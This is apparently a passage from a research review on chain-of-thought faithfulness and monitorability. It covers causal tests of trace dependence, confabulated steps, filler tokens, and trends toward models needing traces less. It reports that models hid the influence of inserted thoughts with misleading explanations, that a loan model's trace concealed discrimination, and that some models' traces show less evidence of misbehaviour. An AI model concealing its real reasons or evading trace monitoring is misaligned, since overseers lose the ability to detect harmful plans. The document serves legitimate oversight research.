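If removing a model's trace leaves its answer unchanged, the model did not need the trace, but it may still use the trace when it is there. A student who recognises a 5-12-13 triangle can see at once that the perimeter is 30, and still write out the working and report the result. If a model did the same, a probe would find 30 before the trace began, and the model would still answer 30 with the trace removed. Both results look like post-hoc reasoning. But if an experimenter changed the 13 in the trace to 14 and deleted the total, this model would answer 31. A model that had picked 30 first and normally copied it from the last line of its trace would still answer 30.

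When either of two routes is enough to produce an answer, changing one at a time can show no effect. Suppose a model rejects a loan application if an unpaid debt appears in either the application or the trace. Deleting the debt from the application alone doesn't change the decision, and neither does only swapping in a trace that doesn't mention it. The direct and indirect effects on approval are therefore both zero, and the total effect comes entirely from the interaction between the two routes.

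Running the experiment in the other direction reveals both routes. If the experiment starts without the debt, adding it to either place is enough for a rejection, so the direct and indirect effects on rejection are both 1 and the interaction is −1. Backup components inside a network cause the same problem for patching. Reporting all four cells shows the redundancy, which can be missed if a study reports only the indirect effect from a single starting point.

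### Writing on after the answer is settled

A model can need part of its chain of thought and not use the rest. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to find the step at which a model settles on its answer. They used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from any layer into next-token probabilities, skipping the later layers. At the end of each reasoning step, they counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They then checked whether that answer had already appeared in the text.

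The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps, averaged over nine open models and seven benchmarks. Agreement ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning task, to 91.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The most common mismatch, 58.0% of those detected, was a step in which the decoded probability barely changed while the trace continued. Li and colleagues call these "confabulated steps".

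Replacing the text of confabulated steps changed accuracy by only −0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more. Cutting the trace at a confabulated step also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. Part of that difference may come from position, because a cut made after the model has settled on its answer probably keeps more of the working.

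This is good evidence that much of the late text doesn't affect the answer, but it doesn't show that the earlier text had no effect either. If a model works out its answer in the first six steps of a ten-step trace, an experimenter can replace the last four without changing the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the same behaviour, which they called "performative" chain of thought. According to Li and colleagues' summary of those results, traces often continue after the model has internally committed to an answer, especially on easier tasks, while on some harder tasks the model's belief really does change partway through.

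A model may also commit to an answer early and still benefit from its trace. In five models, agreement between the decoded and written answers tended to be lower where the trace improved accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42. This result depends heavily on ProsQA, and a rank-based version of the correlation was not significant. Still, it does not support the idea that the trace is unnecessary when the decoded and written answers disagree.

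Li and colleagues labelled a large jump in the decoded probability "hidden reasoning" if the text showed no matching change. If such a jump were part of an unfinished computation, cutting the trace there should have lowered accuracy compared with a random cut, but it raised accuracy. They now think that many of these jumps mark the moment when the model finishes settling on its answer. A sudden internal change with no matching change in the text is therefore weak evidence of hidden reasoning.

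### What the decoded answer can miss

The 61.9% agreement is hard to interpret by itself. Two unrelated signals that were each positive half the time would agree on 50% of steps. Even a lens that never detects anything will agree with the text on 90% of steps if the answer appears only in the last tenth of a trace.

The logit lens shows what the model is about to write, and in the middle of a trace that is usually not the answer. The model could hold the answer in a form that later layers use but the lens misses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss answers that the model stores nonlinearly or spreads over several tokens. Their measure also tracks the correct answer, so when a model is heading for a wrong one, the measure doesn't show when the model reached that answer.

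Two of the supporting checks are weaker than they look. The decoded probability changed by less than 0.001 in 90.1% of confabulated steps, but the researchers had defined these steps by how little it changed. A probability can also stay flat because it is low. "Premature convergence" means that the decoded answer locks in at least two steps before the text states it. It was absent in 85% of confabulated steps, so many of them may not follow an early commitment.

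The other check subtracts the answer's direction from the hidden states to test whether the decoded signal affects the output. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on ProsQA. But the researchers tried four strengths and reported the one with the largest effect. A strength of 1 removes the answer's component, while a strength of 10 replaces it with −9 times its original value. The larger strength pushes the model strongly away from writing the answer, and would probably do so even if the signal had played no part in its reasoning.

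### Errors that the model repairs

If a planted error leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not have used the step, or it may have read the step, detected the error and worked around it. If it writes "that should be 13, not 14", it must have processed the planted 14. But it may not have used the original 13, because it could have checked the step against an answer it already had.

The experimenter can test whether a correction mattered by deleting it. Suppose the model continues from the planted 14, writes a correction, and answers 30. The experimenter then removes the correction, closes the reasoning section and asks again. If the answer becomes 31, the first answer depended on the written correction. If it stays at 30, the model either recalculated without writing or never relied on that part of the trace.

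The recovery rates that earlier sections report for reasoning models are therefore poor evidence that those models ignore their traces. QwQ-32B wrote 16% more text after a wrong step, and it may well have needed that text to recover.

### Words or extra computation

If a model uses its chain of thought only for extra computation, it should do equally well when filler, such as rows of dots, replaces the words.

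*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), the New York University study mentioned in the first section, showed that filler can match a real chain of thought on certain tasks. The models that benefited had needed special training. Commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better on common benchmarks with filler than when answering directly. Filler lets a model do more calculations in parallel, but it can't carry an intermediate result from a late layer back to the first one, as a written number can.

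Newer models can use filler without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately, filler raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%, far more than chance would explain. Accuracy was similar when the prompt didn't explain the filler (50.4%) and when it described the filler as a distraction (51.1%), so the gain doesn't seem to come from the instructions changing how the model approached the problem.

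Patching experiments by Brauer and colleagues show that the hidden states at filler tokens can hold intermediate results. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on retrieving facts, combining numbers and manipulating strings. Attention carried information from the question to the filler and from there to the answer, and the researchers could decode intermediate values from the hidden states at the filler. A swapped-text test would show no effect here, because replacing one row of dots with another leaves the text unchanged.

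For ordinary traces, most of the evidence points to the content. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled repeated answers to the same questions from 25 models. They paired traces that followed the same plan but differed in length by a factor of at least 1.5. The models had written both traces, so neither was off-policy. The table gives the percentage-point difference in accuracy (longer traces minus shorter ones) on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. Two language models judged which traces shared a plan.

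| Models | Local judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 | −2.4 |

Extra length alone made almost no difference for most reasoning models. When longer traces did better, the extra text tended to contain checks, such as substituting a result back into the problem. Restating or elaborating on a step made no difference. Longer traces would have looked harmful if the comparison had not matched traces by plan, because models write more when they have trouble solving a problem.

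However, both traces in each pair already contained a full line of reasoning. The comparison shows that padding an adequate trace helps a model little, but the model could still need the computation that the shorter trace provides. In a second experiment that tests this more directly, Wang and Reid padded concise traces with fluent text that contained no reasoning and gave the padded traces to six models. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. On every model, a more detailed trace of similar length gave accuracy 2 to 25 points higher than the padded one.

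Wang and Reid also replaced every number in a set of rewritten traces with a placeholder. The advantage of verbose traces over concise ones grew to about 3.2 times its original size, probably because a concise trace consists mostly of numbers and has little left without them. The models would not write text like this, and Wang and Reid treat the result as a stress test. They conclude that length alone can't explain the benefit of a trace, but they don't rule out that extra computation contributes to it.

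### Must a faithful trace determine the answer?

Many studies treat a trace as faithful only if the answer depends on the question solely through the trace's text. The question's direct effect on the answer is then zero, whatever the trace contains. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that this full dependence on the trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness and may not be desirable.

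A trace can be true even if editing it has no effect on the answer, because the same internal reasoning can produce both the trace and the answer. On an easy question, the model may work everything out before it writes, then report its reasoning accurately in the trace and its conclusion in the answer. The recall case in the first section is an example.

A large effect isn't enough to show that the model uses the reasoning a reader sees, because the answer can depend on the text in a way the reader can't see. A trace might seem to give one argument for option A while its wording encodes a different one. The answer would then depend entirely on the trace, but not on the visible argument. A paraphrase that kept the meaning but destroyed the code would expose this. Lanham and colleagues found no sign of such a code in their 2023 tests.

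The argument about desirability uses a thought experiment. An experimenter asks you what language people mostly speak in Paris, then uses a machine to control your voice. You hear yourself say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine switches off just before the last word of your answer. You can then either contradict yourself by saying "French" or say "Italian", which you know is false. A test that plants errors in a trace would count "French" as the unfaithful answer.

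According to nostalgebraist, this also explains why larger models often appear less faithful in such tests, because more questions are as easy for them as the one about Paris. Lanham and colleagues had suggested the same explanation for their own results. However, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* notes that in Lanham and colleagues' data, a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its trace more than both smaller and larger models did, so this dependence doesn't simply decline with size.

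The essay also compares traces with other ways of interpreting a network. Researchers call it self-repair when they disable one internal component and another compensates. They find it inconvenient, but they don't conclude that the disabled component was deceptive or stop studying it. In nostalgebraist's view, when an answer survives an edit to the trace, researchers likewise shouldn't conclude that the trace is deceptive or stop studying it.

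The argument is a sound objection to defining faithfulness as full dependence, but a weaker one to the tests themselves. The answer "French" shows that the question can override the trace, which is what a direct effect measures. The experimenter makes a mistake if they then report that result as evidence that the explanation is false.

### Why overseers still want dependence

People who want to use traces for oversight can accept all of this and still have a reason to care whether a model depends on them. If a model happens to describe its reasoning accurately but doesn't need the description, further training could make the description less accurate without making the model worse at its tasks. A model that can carry out a harmful plan only by writing it down, however, would lose that ability if it stopped writing the plan down.

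In the Paris example, it is good that the model can ignore a false trace and give a true answer. But a model that can do this might also ignore a harmless trace and take a harmful action. An overseer who reads only the trace needs some assurance that this won't happen, and the correct answer in this example doesn't provide it.

Monitoring for serious harm requires a narrower kind of dependence than the one nostalgebraist rejects. The trace can omit some influences on the answer, as long as the model can't do serious harm without leaving some evidence in the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons to think that this often holds. Transformers have to write out their reasoning on hard enough tasks, and models struggle to suppress information in their traces even when told to. nostalgebraist also accepts the first reason, and uses it to argue that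 people should read traces more.

Experiments with hints offer some support. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* describes a replication across eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, but they had to write out the computation in the trace when a hint required real computation to use. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR asked whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and found that they might.

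This reply depends on the task being hard for the model, and it applies better to the model's calculations than to its motives. Bürger and colleagues found traces that were necessary for a diagnosis but almost never mentioned attributes that had influenced it. A model may need to write out how to carry out a plan, but not why it chose it.

### Needing the trace less

A task that requires a trace today may not require one in the next model. Pachocki and colleagues (OpenAI, November 2026) examined how training and architecture affect what models can do without a trace in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Models that predicted text better before further training (those with lower perplexity) were better at reasoning without a trace. Some architectural changes also helped.

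The study also looked at a second ability, which is how far a model can control what it writes in its trace. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control. Pachocki and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also finds that perplexity is strongly correlated with ability without a trace, and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

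OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be an early case. According to The Stack, OpenAI found that the model's reasoning traces were often shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour. The model was also better able to do tasks without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI was confident that changes to the model's architecture had not caused this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

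The direct and indirect effects may not reveal this change. As a model improves, it can move from the first row of the table at the start of this section to the third, from working out the answer in the trace to knowing the answer and deriving it anyway. Its direct effect stays at 0 and its indirect effect at 1, and only the last column changes. Developers who want to know whether a model still needs its trace therefore have to keep testing it without one, on tasks as hard as those they want to monitor.

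### Inserted thoughts and later explanations

A large effect can come from a small part of the trace. If the last line states an answer, the model may copy it regardless of the reasoning above, so it helps to cut the trace before its conclusion. Similarly, if an inserted sentence tells the model what to answer, the model may follow that sentence without using the rest of the reasoning.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues asked three open reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 requests had an item that the models almost always included, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers inserted a thought at the start of the model's reasoning that it should leave that item out. In the "extreme" version, the reason was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans.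 In the "plausible" version, it was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. The model then continued reasoning and wrote its list.

The researchers collected 45,000 lists, 15,000 of them without an inserted thought. They also asked the models why they hadn't mentioned the item. The table shows, in percent, how often the item appeared in the list and how often the model acknowledged the inserted reason.

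| Model | Item listed, no inserted thought | Item listed, extreme reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Acknowledged, extreme reason | Acknowledged, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The inserted thoughts clearly changed the answers. When asked why, the models mostly gave other explanations, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. Hao and colleagues conclude that models follow reasoning in their traces while concealing its influence.

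The effect on the lists doesn't show that the models acted on the stated reasons, because every inserted thought also contained a direct instruction to avoid the item. For Qwen3-235B, citing hatred of humans had almost the same effect as citing a mild concern about pseudoscience, so the instruction may have caused most of it. Inserting the instruction and the reason separately would show how much each contributed.

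The low rates of acknowledgement don't show that the traces were unfaithful either. The inserted thought was in the trace, where any reader could have seen why Einstein was missing. Only the explanation that the model gave when questioned afterwards was misleading.

Some of the rates may also be too low. To count as an acknowledgement, a response had to restate the inserted reason and attribute it to the model's own decision. One response that called the omission a deliberate but arguably flawed editorial choice didn't qualify. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing or for all 30,000 lists with an inserted thought. In the plausible condition, 43.6% of DeepSeek-R1's lists still contained the item, so there was no omission to explain. If the researchers asked about those lists too, the model's 35.3% acknowledgement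 rate would rise to about 63% when counting only lists that left the item out. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%, so it does seem to avoid repeating those reasons.

Hao and colleagues looked for a cause in Qwen3-8B's activations. While the model gave its explanations, its activations aligned more with a direction associated with sycophancy than with directions associated with dishonesty or evil. The highest correlation across the 50 items was 0.56. This alignment suggests that the model was trying to give an acceptable answer, but a model that had no access to the real cause and had to guess would be expected to do the same. In at least one response, the model described the instruction in its hidden reasoning, so it had access to the cause in that case.

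A small case study supports inserting the thought inside the trace. When a thought about Abraham Lincoln was in the user's message, the model treated it as the user's request. When the same thought was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model treated it as something in the assistant's thinking section. The model adopted the thought as its own decision only when it was inside the trace.

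### Reasoning steered by a hint

A trace can contain the reasons the model used to reach its answer and still omit why it arrived at those reasons. In the transplant experiment by Macar and colleagues, traces produced with the professor's hint drifted gradually towards the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The indirect effect is large in such a case, but reading the trace more closely won't reveal the hint.

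Researchers disagree about whether leaving out a hint makes a trace unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the omission often makes the trace incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can describe everything a network computes. In their experiments, many traces that failed the test of mentioning the hint passed other tests of faithfulness, and in some models over half did. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they had a larger reasoning budget, so some omissions may be due to a lack of space.

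But some omissions matter more than others. The loan model's remarks about a $1,090 shortfall did affect its recommendations, but it would have written them differently for an applicant of another nationality. A loan officer who read only the trace would correctly learn which reasons the model used without learning that it was discriminating. To detect the discrimination, someone has to suspect that nationality matters, change it, and compare the traces the model writes.
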